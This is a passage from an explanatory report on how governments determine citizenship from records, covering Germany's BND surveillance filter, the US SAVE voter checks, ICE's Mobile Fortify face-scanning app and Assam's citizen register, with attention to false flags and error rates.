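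This is a sensible generalisation, but nationality is only a proxy for being within reach. The Turkish citizen from Berlin will be back from Izmir in two weeks, while a German who emigrated to Chile as a child may never return. The court acknowledged that its reasoning applies most strongly to Germans who are abroad briefly, but it extended the protection to all Germans abroad. A rule based on residence would fit that reasoning better, although residence would be no easier for a filter to establish than nationality.

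The court accepted broad surveillance of foreigners partly because the BND could only gather information. The 2026 law also lets it act against threats from abroad, for example by disabling the servers of state-backed hackers. Schantz argued that this undermines the justification for the BND's broad surveillance powers. The draft he assessed allowed such measures only against foreign powers and forbade aiming them at anyone's life or health, but he pointed out that they could still affect people who have fundamental rights. For example, if a Kenyan company unknowingly shared a server with the hackers, the BND could take its website offline, even if nobody who works there had ever been to Germany.

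## SAVE: checking the citizenship of millions of American voters

The BND's filter has to guess who is German from addresses and cable routes. American election officials start with much better information. They have a name and birth date for everyone on the voter roll, and often part of a Social Security number. Since May 2025 they have been able to look up whole rolls at once in SAVE, the Department of Homeland Security's system for checking citizenship and immigration status.

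Only citizens may vote in federal elections, but most states don't ask for proof of citizenship when someone registers. Applicants swear that they are citizens, and lying is a crime. Looking up voters in SAVE could therefore find noncitizens who registered by mistake or dishonestly, but a citizen could also lose her registration if the records are wrong.

### Before and after the expansion

Congress created SAVE in 1986 so benefits offices could check applicants' immigration status. For nearly four decades, it mainly searched Homeland Security's immigration records, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Officials looked up one person at a time and generally had to enter a number the department had assigned that person, such as an alien registration number (A-number). Most native-born citizens have no such number,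 and election offices seldom know the A-numbers of immigrants on their rolls.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered Homeland Security to give state and local election officials free access to systems for checking citizenship. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the Homeland Security agency that runs SAVE, had 30 days to rebuild it. According to a joint investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica, USCIS official David Jennings later said on a video call, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks."

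The rebuilt system now searches the Social Security Administration's master file, which covers native-born citizens as well as immigrants. It also now accepts a Social Security number, or just the last four digits, in place of an A-number, and lets a state upload its entire voter roll as one file.

### How a check works

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described most of the process in its June 2026 ruling. The government's top Supreme Court lawyer added details about the later stages, as Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, told the justices. A check runs as follows:

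1. The election office fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number, plus an A-number if it has one, and uploads the file.
2. SAVE sends the details to the Social Security Administration, which reports separately whether the number, the name and the birth date match its records.
3. The Social Security Administration also returns a citizenship code. "A" means a citizen, "B" means a foreigner with permission to work, and "E" means a foreign student with restricted permission to work. Some records have no code. The reply may also include a place of birth, an A-number and a sign that the person has died.
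4. If the code is for a citizen, the search ends and the state receives the answer "U.S. Citizen (per SSA Record)."
5. If the code suggests a foreigner and an A-number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. If those don't confirm citizenship either, a USCIS analyst reviews the case by hand, using paper files if necessary.
6. If the code suggests a foreigner and no A-number is available, the automated search stops, and SAVE asks the state to resubmit the case with one.

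The process takes between a few seconds and several days. The analyst may return an answer such as "U.S. Citizen" or "Lawful Permanent Resident," or request more documents. Under Homeland Security's standard agreement, a state that receives anything other than confirmation of citizenship must ask the voter for proof.

### Why a citizen can look like a foreigner

Suppose Priya moved from India to St. Louis in 2012 to work as an engineer. When she applied for a Social Security number, the Social Security Administration correctly gave her code "B." In 2022 she became an American citizen and registered to vote. USCIS recorded her naturalisation, but her code is still "B" because she does not have to tell the Social Security Administration until she next asks for a replacement card or claims a benefit.

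Missouri now uploads Priya's name, birth date and last four digits. All of them match, so SAVE has found the right record, but its citizenship code has been out of date since 2022. If her Social Security file includes her A-number, SAVE can go on to the immigration records and should find the naturalisation. If it doesn't, the search stops, because SAVE can't reach the proof of her citizenship in USCIS's files without her A-number, and Missouri doesn't have it.

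A USCIS official explained this problem to Missouri after one search listed a voter in the state as a noncitizen and a later search listed the same voter as a citizen. According to The Texas Tribune, the official said that some of the department's most accurate citizenship information still could not be searched without the voter's Homeland Security number. Department staff also wrote in an internal document in July 2025, two months after the launch, that flaws in the Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results."

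An A-number might not help someone who became a citizen through a parent. Anthony Nel, a Texas resident, came to the United States from South Africa at eight and automatically became a citizen at 16 when his parents did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility*. A child in this position takes no oath, so immigration records may still show only a green card, and even a careful analyst could reach the wrong answer. A passport would prove citizenship, but SAVE did not have passport data when it ran Missouri's first search in the autumn of 2025. Texas flagged Nel that October, although the government had already issued him a passport.

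According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS told Congress that cases like Nel's are among the most common in which its staff mistake a citizen for a foreigner. The other common case is someone born abroad who was a citizen from birth but never obtained an official record of citizenship.

These records were wrong because they did not show that a person had become a citizen or had citizenship through a parent, not because anyone had altered them. The errors fall mainly on citizens born abroad, because most people born in the United States have been citizens all their lives.

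### How many people SAVE flagged

By May 2026, states had run at least 67 million voter registrations through SAVE. USCIS counted 60 million in the first year, from April 2025, and North Carolina then submitted another 7.4 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that USCIS reported about 24,000 potential noncitizens among the first 60 million, or one registration in 2,500. The same checks produced about 350,000 matches to people who appeared to have died, so most of the flags concerned possible deaths rather than citizenship.

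An earlier count was lower. According to The Texas Tribune, by early 2026 seven states with about 35 million registered voters had publicly reported roughly 4,200 flags, or 120 per million. Texas alone flagged 2,724 people out of more than 18 million, about 150 per million.

Part of the difference may come from which voters the states chose to check. Missouri first submitted only about 6,000 voters it already had some reason to suspect, and SAVE flagged more than 1,200 people in seven of the state's largest counties. A list of suspects will produce more flags per million than a complete roll, so the national figure of 400 is not a good estimate for an ordinary state.

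### How many of the flags were wrong

County officials began checking the names, and some recognised their neighbours. In Boone County, Missouri, the second person on the list had registered to vote at his naturalisation ceremony with help from the county clerk's staff, whose initials were on his form.

The table shows what several counties found. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica collected the Missouri and Texas figures, and the Arizona figures come from KJZZ's *Mayes* (2026). For Missouri, the third column counts the names the state dropped when it issued corrected lists in January 2026.

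| County | People flagged | Found to be citizens | Flags known to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona (people who had voted) | 60 | 52 | 87% |

None of these figures comes from a random sample, and they differ partly because some counties had checked more of their cases than others. Denton's staff had settled only 26 of their 84 cases. Twelve of those people proved to be citizens, and 14 had written on their registration forms that they were not. The flags known to be false were therefore 14 percent of all flags and 46 percent of the settled ones. The other 58 people could be citizens or noncitizens, so 14 percent is a minimum. Across the 97 Texas counties that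 had done some checking, more than 5 percent of flagged voters turned out to be citizens, which is also a minimum.

Sources conflict on how many people in Travis County were wrongly flagged. The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of the 97 people flagged there had proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. The Washington Times, citing the county, put the number at 65. The larger figure may reflect later checks. The share wrongly flagged is at least 11 percent or at least 67 percent, depending on which figure is right.

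Maricopa's recorder had flagged 207 people in all, but the county attorney's finding covers only the 60 who had cast ballots. Flagged citizens are presumably more likely to have voted than flagged foreigners, so the share of false flags among all 207 is probably below 87 percent.

SAVE also flagged people who did not belong on the rolls. In at least seven Texas counties, officials found 94 people who had truthfully stated on their applications that they were not citizens but were registered by county staff anyway, according to an earlier report in The Texas Tribune. None of them had voted. The counties checked only the people SAVE flagged, so we don't know how many noncitizens it wrongly identifies as citizens.

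### What "98 percent accurate" means

USCIS has cut SAVE's accuracy target from 99 to 97 percent, The Washington Times reported in May 2026. Measured accuracy fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025. USCIS said that its cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees to buyouts.

These rates measure how often USCIS employees got the right answer when they checked a case by hand, not how often SAVE is wrong about voters or what share of its flags are false. If SAVE were wrong about 2 percent of 60 million voters, that would be 1.2 million people, but it flagged only about 24,000. If 2 percent of those flags were false, there would be 480 false flags in the whole country, fewer than the 558 in St. Louis County alone, although USCIS may have corrected some lists before it counted the 24,000.

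The manual rate also appears to leave out people like Priya. If SAVE has no A-number for her, her case stops before it reaches an analyst, so no employee gives an answer to count as right or wrong.

Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which supports checking voters' citizenship, told The Washington Times that 98 percent was pretty good for a government programme. That may be a fair judgement of the analysts, but it doesn't help a county clerk decide what to think of a name on a list.

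The clerk needs to know the system's precision, meaning the share of flagged people who are in fact noncitizens. Precision can be poor even when the system makes very few mistakes. SAVE flagged 4,200 people among 35 million voters. If half of those flagged were citizens, roughly as in Boone County, SAVE would have wrongly flagged 2,100 citizens, or about one in 17,000, but its precision would be only 50 percent.

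This happens because the rolls contain so few noncitizens. If a system examines 35 million citizens and a few thousand noncitizens, an error rate of one in 17,000 among the citizens is enough to produce as many false flags as true ones. Even if all 4,200 flags were false, SAVE would still have classified 99.988 percent of citizens correctly.

The average also doesn't show which voters are wrongly flagged. If 2 million of the 35 million voters were naturalised and all 2,100 false flags fell on them, about one naturalised voter in 950 would have to prove her citizenship again, and none of the other 33 million would. An official could truthfully call the system almost perfect for voters in general, even though naturalised citizens had good reason to distrust it.

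### The purges in Florida and Texas

States had made similar mistakes with driving-licence records. In 2012 Florida compared its voter roll with licence files and found about 180,000 possible noncitizens. It sent county officials about 2,600 of the names, many of which turned out to be those of citizens. Florida then used the old version of SAVE, with A-numbers from the licence files, to cut the list to about 200, and removed 85 people from the roll. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the state had acted too close to an election.

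Texas used a similar method to flag about 95,000 people in 2019. According to The Texas Tribune, the state had to abandon the effort when it became clear that the method had misidentified thousands of citizens, many of them naturalised. The licence office had recorded these people as foreigners when they applied, as the Social Security Administration did with Priya, and some had become citizens before their licences expired.

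Using SAVE, Texas flagged 2,724 people in 2025, about 3 percent of the number it flagged in 2019. SAVE is clearly better at confirming that most immigrants on the rolls are citizens. But the remaining errors have the same cause, and Florida's experience suggests that SAVE can correct them much more often when it has the person's A-number.

### Does a flag only start an inquiry?

The government's main defence is that SAVE doesn't disqualify anyone. Sauer told the Supreme Court that SAVE "never asserts that anyone is not a citizen" and only reports whether the federal government can confirm citizenship. States decide what to do next, but their agreement with Homeland Security requires them to seek more evidence about anyone whose citizenship SAVE doesn't confirm, and to offer notice and a hearing, or whatever other process the law provides, before removing a voter.

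The first part of this defence is hard to accept. SAVE can return the answer "Lawful Permanent Resident," and a permanent resident is not a citizen. Homeland Security has also treated the flags as more than gaps in its records. By March 2026 it had referred more than 20,000 of the names to its criminal investigators, according to The Washington Times.

The second part depends on the state. The table draws on The Philadelphia Inquirer for Ohio, Kansas and North Carolina, and on The Texas Tribune for Missouri and Texas.

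| State | What follows a flag | Can the person vote meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | A hearing before the county can cancel a challenged registration | Yes |
| Texas | A notice, then cancellation if the voter sends no proof within 30 days | Until the deadline |
| Kansas | The registration stays "in suspense" until officials resolve the case | Yes, but the ballot may not count |
| Ohio | The county board must "promptly" cancel the registration of anyone the state identifies as a noncitizen | Not until the person shows proof |
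| Missouri, November 2025 | The state told counties to suspend voters while it checked | No |

North Carolina's procedure fits the government's description, but Missouri suspended people first and investigated afterwards. When asked whether that was a problem, Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said it was a "good point." The election board in the city of St. Louis followed its lawyer's advice and took no action against the voters flagged there.

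In Texas a flag does begin an inquiry, but the county cancels the registration if the voter doesn't answer. The letter Nel received looked to him like junk mail. His passport had expired, the new one took more than 30 days to arrive, and the county cancelled his registration. The League of Women Voters, which sued over SAVE, identified four naturalised members whom Texas had asked for proof of citizenship. Two supplied it and stayed registered. The other two did not, and their registrations remained cancelled when the case reached the Supreme Court.

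Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, responded to such objections by saying that voters can restore their registration at once by showing proof of citizenship. That is true for someone who has the papers and knows there is a problem. Freda Levenson, a lawyer for the ACLU of Ohio, pointed out that a voter may learn of the cancellation too late to vote.

Texas could also have done much of the checking itself, which could have spared some citizens the letter and the deadline. In seven counties, 193 of the 565 people flagged had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship. The secretary of state's office sent out the lists without asking the department, and a spokesperson said the office was not an investigative agency. When Potter County asked, it quickly learned that the department had proof of citizenship for three of the nine people on its list.

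### The courts and the November election

Judge Sooknanan's ruling of 22 June 2026 switched off the rebuilt SAVE for most states. Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had a settlement with Homeland Security that guaranteed them some of the new features, and a federal court in Florida enforced it on 7 July. For the rest of the summer, those four states could use searches that other states could not.

The government argued on appeal that the rebuilt system was more accurate than the old one and so could not injure anyone. Michael Morley, an election-law professor, said in KSAT's *Judge blocks feds from using immigration database to check voter eligibility* (2026) that the ruling left the government giving states less accurate information than it could. They are probably right about any single search, since the old SAVE could not confirm most native-born citizens. But the old system was too cumbersome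 for states to check their whole voter rolls. A more accurate system can still produce more false flags if officials use it on 60 million people instead of a few thousand.

On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused, 2–1, to suspend the ruling. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it, 6–3. Its unsigned opinion relied on the government's duty under immigration law to answer states' questions about citizenship, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that burdening or disenfranchising "even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to the government. As of 29 November, the Supreme Court docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) showed no further order.

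The majority and the dissent both expected the decision to have a limited effect on the November election, because federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically in the last 90 days. States could still use SAVE to look into individual voters, as Reichmann reported. They could also make voting harder without removing anyone. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), published days before the vote, described several examples:

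- North Carolina sent letters to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began. The state election board confirmed that citizens among them could still vote, but the letters were vague enough to put some people off.
- Utah could not verify the citizenship of more than 5,000 voters, many of them older people who had needed no documents when they registered. It mailed more than 4,000 who had not replied a ballot with only the federal races on it.

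In Maricopa County, 24 of the 52 people the county attorney had cleared still could not vote two weeks before election day. Eighteen of them had signed up for postal ballots, which the county was supposed to have sent on 7 October. Arizona's attorney general threatened to sue the recorder. The recorder had moved the voters to a "not eligible" category on suspicion alone, although state rules require confirmation that a voter is not a citizen before their registration is cancelled.

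The Justice Department sent its own lists of suspected noncitizens to five states, according to Outlook India's *Trump Noncitizen Voter Lists* (2026). The administration had compared voter records with federal databases, but the published accounts don't say whether it used SAVE. The California list named 20,930 people, and the department wanted the state to hold back their ballots until someone verified their citizenship. Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026) reported that UCLA researchers could not find 8,880 of the names on the state's current voter roll and that at least 22 of the people appeared to be citizens. A district judge refused to order California to set the ballots aside, and on 30 October, four days before the election, a federal appeals court refused too.

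## Mobile Fortify: face scans that return an immigration status

American immigration officers can deport foreigners but not citizens. When an officer stops someone on the street, the officer may have no name to look up and no document to read. Since May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, for these stops. The officer photographs the person's face, and the app searches government photographs for a match and shows who the person may be, often with an immigration status.

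The app uses a person's face to look up their record, much as SAVE uses a name and birth date. It doesn't infer citizenship from the person's features. A face match depends on how similar two photographs are, so it is less definite than a birth date match, which is either exact or not.

### From a photograph to a status

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, built the app and runs the matching. ICE neither owns nor tested the software that compares the faces, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems. A scan works like this:

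1. The officer takes the photograph, and the phone sends it to CBP with the location.
2. CBP's software, which comes from the company NEC, compares it with stored photographs, many of them taken when people entered the country.
3. The app displays "possible matches" and the details on file for them. These can include a name, nationality, A-number, possible citizenship status, possible visa overstay and any deportation order, according to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by a legal advocacy group.
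4. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingers instead, and the system searches Homeland Security's main fingerprint database, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes.

The app searches a gallery of more than 200 million images, according to user manuals cited in Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports 1.2 billion images in the underlying databases. Both figures could be right if a scan searches only part of the databases.

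### The wrong person or the wrong record

Suppose Claire, the dual national from Lyon, once flew to New York on her French passport, although the law requires citizens to enter on an American one. Years later she moves back to Boston, and an officer scans her face. The app finds the right file, but the file describes a French visitor who seems to have overstayed. An out-of-date record could also make a naturalised citizen like Priya look like a foreigner.

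Denise was born in Ohio, has never left the country and has never given the federal government a photograph. If the app matches her to a Honduran woman with a deportation order, every detail on the screen may be accurate, but the details describe the other woman.

| Person scanned | What the officer may see | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Claire, matched to her own file | A French visitor who overstayed | Proof of American citizenship |
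| Denise, matched to a stranger | A Honduran woman with a deportation order | Fingerprints, or identification with her photograph |
| Denise, with no match | No record | Nothing to correct |
| Luis, who crossed the border undetected, with no match | No record | Nothing to correct |

Fingerprints would help Denise but not Claire, because they would only confirm that the French visitor's file is Claire's. An officer who runs another biometric check whenever a result is doubtful can therefore correct only mistakes about identity.

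### When no face matches

The app returns the same blank result for Denise and Luis, although one is a citizen and the other is in the country illegally. An ICE officer in Florida said the app finds a match if someone has been arrested before and their photograph is in a database, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. A blank means only that the software found no sufficiently similar photograph, perhaps because the new one was blurred, so it is not evidence that someone is a citizen or a foreigner.

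Under Homeland Security's internal privacy document, ICE "will take no action" on anyone who does not match a list called the Fortify the Border Hotlist, unless circumstances suggest another violation of the law, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. This default is more lenient than the NSA's presumption that a person in an unknown location is foreign. But the exception is broad, and the officer still has whatever suspicion prompted the stop. CBP also keeps the photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen and nothing matched.

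The document says the app returns no further information about anyone who isn't on the hotlist. Just Futures Law doubts this is always true, because agents have reportedly learned from the app that someone was a US citizen. Homeland Security has not defined who is on the list.

### Why a larger gallery produces more false matches

A false match occurs when photographs of two different people are similar enough that the software treats them as the same person. Checking a traveller against her own passport takes one comparison, while searching a gallery of N people takes about N, and each comparison can produce a false match. If the false-match rate for a single comparison is f, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery will produce N × f false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

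The department's inventory gives no false-match rate for Mobile Fortify, and it still listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress" after the app was in use. The table therefore uses a very low assumed rate, one in a billion, and counts every image as a different person.

| Size of gallery | Average number of false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | One in a billion |
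| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 200 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1.2 billion | 1.2 | 70% |

With these numbers, software that almost never confuses two people at a passport desk would return a stranger's name for nearly one in five people like Denise. ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to a lawsuit cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. If 20,000 of those scans were of people with no photograph in a gallery of 200 million, about 3,600 would have produced at least one false match.

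CBP could reduce the chance of a false match to one in a thousand by setting a stricter threshold, with a false match rate of one in 200 billion per comparison. The 3,600 would then fall to about 20, but the software would also reject more correct matches, especially from poor photographs. If the app reveals only people on the hotlist, N is the length of that list, and far fewer people would receive a stranger's name.

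The formula also holds only if faces resemble each other at random, but relatives look alike, and face recognition systems are more likely to confuse people of the same sex, age and ancestry. A gallery built largely from visa application and border crossing photos probably contains more close lookalikes of a Mexican American citizen than of a citizen whose family came from Norway.

Street photographs make the task harder. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face-recognition software for the government, found that even photographs from border crossings are difficult. People turn or tilt their heads, the background light varies, and cheap cameras record little detail, according to a passage quoted by Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU. A phone picture of someone walking away at dusk is likely to be worse still, and much worse than a posed visa photograph. If the picture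 is poor enough, the person's own record may score lower than a stranger's, so the software can return the wrong name even for people who are in the gallery.

### Two wrong names in Oregon

On 30 October 2025, ICE detained a woman in Woodburn, Oregon, who is originally from Mexico and whom the court calls M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her, and the app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not," according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. A second search returned a different person. Both names were wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

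The second scan exposed the problem because it returned a different identity from the first. If the officer had stopped after one scan, the only sign of an error would have been a feeling of doubt. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that nothing short of fingerprinting would have provided certainty. ICE had detained the woman before scanning her, and nobody has said that she is a citizen, so her case is evidence of bad matching, not of a citizen being labelled foreign.

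The officers' other app, Elite, may matter more for citizens than Mobile Fortify. It mapped where people with an "immigration nexus" lived. That could mean any past contact with immigration authorities, even by someone who had since naturalised, and an officer testified that the app's leads were generally "not accurate." Officers who follow such a map will scan more naturalised citizens than they would on an ordinary street, and those citizens' files may be out of date.

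In February 2026 the judge barred officers in Oregon from making immigration arrests without a warrant unless they first had good reason to think the person would escape. The injunction does not forbid officers from using the app. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

### Have false matches led to the detention of citizens?

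Immigration agents detained at least 519 citizens between President Trump's inauguration and 21 October 2026, according to ProPublica's *Search More Than 500 Cases of U.S. Citizens Detained by Immigration Agents*. Homeland Security has repeatedly said it does not arrest citizens. Some cases involved mistaken identity. In the Bronx, three masked agents tackled Jeury Concepcion, a 19-year-old citizen, because they took him for someone else. But ProPublica's summary of his case does not mention a face scan, and there is still no publicly confirmed case of agents detaining a citizen because of a false Mobile Fortify match.

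EPIC (2025) and other groups cited a citizen who, according to ICE, "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity." The error probably came from a system other than Mobile Fortify, because the case was reported in April 2025 and ICE began using the app on 20 May.

Officials say the app has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. This is plausible because a correct match could quickly clear a permanent resident who left her green card at home. But the government does not track detentions of citizens, so it cannot show that the app has reduced them. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology suspects the opposite, Straight Arrow News reported. He worries that ICE may tolerate an inaccurate system because any "match" gives officers a formal reason to detain someone.

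### Can a match outweigh a birth certificate?

In October 2025 Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner. Later accounts, including the Just Futures Law guide, attribute the claim directly to ICE officials, but it appears to rest on Thompson's statement alone.

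Homeland Security at first would neither confirm nor deny its methods. La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reported that by June 2026 the department was calling the results advisory. The department said officers had to confirm them with other information and that they were neither the sole nor the principal basis for enforcement. That statement contradicts the rule Thompson described, but it doesn't show what officials told him or what officers were doing in 2025.

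The department's written policy used to be clearer. Directive 026-11, issued in 2023, said that face recognition used for identification could not be the "sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement. The directive disappeared from the department's website early in the Trump administration, according to Stanley, and in November 2025 EPIC and its allies were still asking whether it was in force. Even if it is, it leaves officers a lot of discretion. Suppose an officer stops Denise because she was speaking Spanish outside a hardware shop, and the app then matches her to the Honduran woman. The officer could cite both her Spanish and the match as grounds for arresting her, so the match would not be the sole basis. The newer promise that a match will not be the principal basis would protect her better, if officers follow it.

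A face match doesn't give an officer a good reason to ignore a birth certificate, though it is reasonable not to take the certificate at face value. It has no photograph to show that it belongs to the person holding it, and people sometimes forge or borrow one. But the certificate is evidence of citizenship, while a correct match is only evidence of who someone is. Claire's Boston birth certificate doesn't conflict with the app's correct finding that she once entered as a French visitor. If the name on Denise's certificate differs from the one on the screen, the dispute is about identity, and fingerprints could help settle it.

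Other parts of the department already use documents in this way. EPIC noted that CBP and the airport security agency check federal identity documents when there is a problem with a face match. One of ProPublica's cases also suggests that officials can accept a birth certificate as proof of citizenship, though the case may not have involved a scan. Officials deported a 25-year-old citizen from Denver who could not prove his citizenship after a traffic stop in Texas. He had agreed to leave after several days without a phone or a lawyer. Officials later let him back into the country on his Colorado birth certificate.

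Someone wrongly matched on the street may have no way to appeal. The department's inventory for 2025 listed the app's appeal process as unfinished, along with its impact assessment and operator training.

### Lawsuits and local police

Illinois and Chicago sued Homeland Security in January 2026. They objected to the department keeping citizens' scans for 15 years and argued that the app goes far beyond what Congress allows, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. The same month, House Democrats introduced a bill to ban the app except at ports of entry, according to Dnews' Greek report *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*. People who observed immigration arrests in Maine have also sued, alleging that agents ran face searches on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit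 shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. Those searches may not have used Mobile Fortify.

The department has been extending face scans to local police who do immigration work for ICE. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could receive an app for this. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access by 19 June.

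A deputy using the local version would see much less than an ICE officer does. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the app would search more than 250 million records and return either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from the agency. This is somewhat less intrusive, because the deputy doesn't see the person's files. But an ICE officer who scans Denise might notice that the Honduran woman on the screen is twenty years older. A deputy with only a code would have to rely on someone at ICE, who has never seen Denise in person, to catch the mistake.

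## Assam's register of citizens: when the person must prove the status

Homeland Security's written rule is that ICE officers should generally take no action when Mobile Fortify finds no match for a face. In the Indian state of Assam, a missing record counted against the person. Officials there asked some 33 million people to prove that they were citizens, and anyone who couldn't was left off a new National Register of Citizens.

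Assam borders Bangladesh, and migration across that border has dominated its politics for decades. The state's first register of citizens dates from 1951. In 1985, after six years of protests, the Assam Accord set a cut-off date of 24 March 1971, just before Bangladesh's war of independence. Migrants who came from Bangladesh after that date were illegal, so applicants had to trace their family back to that date. India doesn't allow dual citizenship, so few people there have two passports, as Claire does, and many of the people in Assam whose status was hard to decide had none.

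### From an old voter list to a family tree

Applicants needed two kinds of evidence, as The Indian Express' *Seven years on, how Assam’s NRC process remains incomplete* explains. The first was "legacy data", usually an entry in the 1951 register or in an electoral roll from before the cut-off. Someone too young to appear there could cite a parent or grandparent, but then also needed documents proving descent from that person. The process went like this:

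1. The state digitised the old records so that people could search them for an ancestor.
2. Families filed more than 6.8 million applications with about 66 million documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Yet to begin issuing rejection slips to 1.9 million left out*.
3. Each family wrote out a tree of the ancestor's descendants. Software built a second tree from all the applications that cited the same ancestor, and officials compared the two. This was meant to catch strangers who had borrowed a real citizen's grandfather.
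4. If the trees disagreed, officials could call the relatives to a hearing.
5. A draft in July 2018 left out about 4 million people, who could then file claims. Officials published the final list on 31 August 2019.
6. Anyone still missing was supposed to receive a rejection slip giving the reasons, and then had 120 days to appeal to a Foreigners Tribunal, a court-like body that decides whether someone is a foreigner.

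The final list included more than 31.1 million people and left out 1,906,657, or almost 6 percent. Some of those left out never filed a claim after the draft, so officials had no further evidence about them.

### How a small fault became an exclusion

Suppose Rahima was born in Assam in 1975. Her father, Abdul Karim, is on the electoral roll of 1966. She never went to school, nobody registered her birth, and she married at 17 and moved to her husband's village. Every electoral roll since then has listed her as her husband's wife. Her father's entry on the 1966 roll is the legacy data she needs, but she has no document showing that she is his daughter.

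In 2017 the Supreme Court let married women in this position use a certificate from the secretary of their village council, but officials had to verify its contents. If the secretary had kept no record of Rahima's family, the certificate might not help her. Her brother has the same parents, but he stayed at school until he was 15 and his school certificate names their father, so he can be on the register without her.

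The family tree could cause problems even for people with good papers. If Rahima's brother listed only the children who still lived near him, his tree would have four names and the software's would have five. If a cousin cited their grandfather's 1951 entry instead, the software would put the cousin in a different tree. A clerk in 1966 might also have written "Karim Sheikh" for Abdul Karim. A hearing could resolve any of these problems, but only if the relatives attended and agreed with each other.

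### Errors in both directions

At least 2.1 million of the 4 million people missing from the draft were on the final list a year later. Either the draft wrongly excluded many citizens or the final list wrongly included many foreigners. The All Assam Students' Union, which signed the 1985 accord, cites the fall in exclusions as a reason to doubt the final list. In November 2026 the Supreme Court asked the national and state governments to respond to the union's request for a re-examination, according to India Today NE's *Supreme Court issues notices to Centre, Assam Government on AASU plea* (2026).

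The most specific evidence that the register includes foreigners comes from its former coordinator, Hitesh Dev Sarma, who wants it all rechecked. India Today NE's *Assam BJP rejects existing NRC without reverification, backs Special Intensive Revision* covers a press release in which a spokesman for the BJP, India's governing party, quoted Sarma's court filing. According to the filing, officials rechecked 30,791 people in one district subdivision, Chhaygaon, in August 2019 and found problems with the eligibility of 7,446 (24 percent), including people whom tribunals had already declared foreign. Sarma also questioned 14,183 of the 64,247 people there whom officials had classed as "original inhabitants", a group the rules let them admit on weaker documentary proof.

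The 24 percent figure from Chhaygaon can't be applied to the whole state. If 24 percent of the people on the register were foreigners, there would be about 7.5 million of them, but the highest official estimate of illegal migrants that the BJP cites is 5 million. Either the area was unusual, or many of the 7,446 were citizens with defective papers. Some only had cases pending before a tribunal, which doesn't make them foreigners.

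The same press release claimed that nearly 1.2 million of the people left out are indigenous to Assam. If so, more than 60 percent of the exclusions were wrong. The party did not explain how it reached this number, and it has a political interest in reopening the register. But the party could be right that the register contains large errors in both directions, because a test of paperwork rejects citizens who lack documents and accepts foreigners with good forgeries.

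### Seven years without a rejection slip

Being left off the register doesn't legally make someone a foreigner. The Indian Express notes that the day after publication, the government promised that nobody would lose rights until they had exhausted their appeals. But nobody has been able to appeal, because nobody has received a rejection slip.

According to an affidavit of 28 September 2026, described by Hindustan Times, the state coordinator says the slips must wait until the Registrar General of India formally notifies the register. The Registrar General can't do that without the data, which the coordinator hasn't handed over because he is still working on the security arrangements that the Supreme Court ordered in August 2019. The 31.1 million people on the register are also waiting for the identity cards they were supposed to get.

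If the slips did go out, Assam's roughly 100 tribunals would struggle to handle the appeals. If all 1.9 million people appealed and each tribunal decided ten cases every working day, deciding them all would take more than seven years.

### West Bengal: software that reopened settled cases

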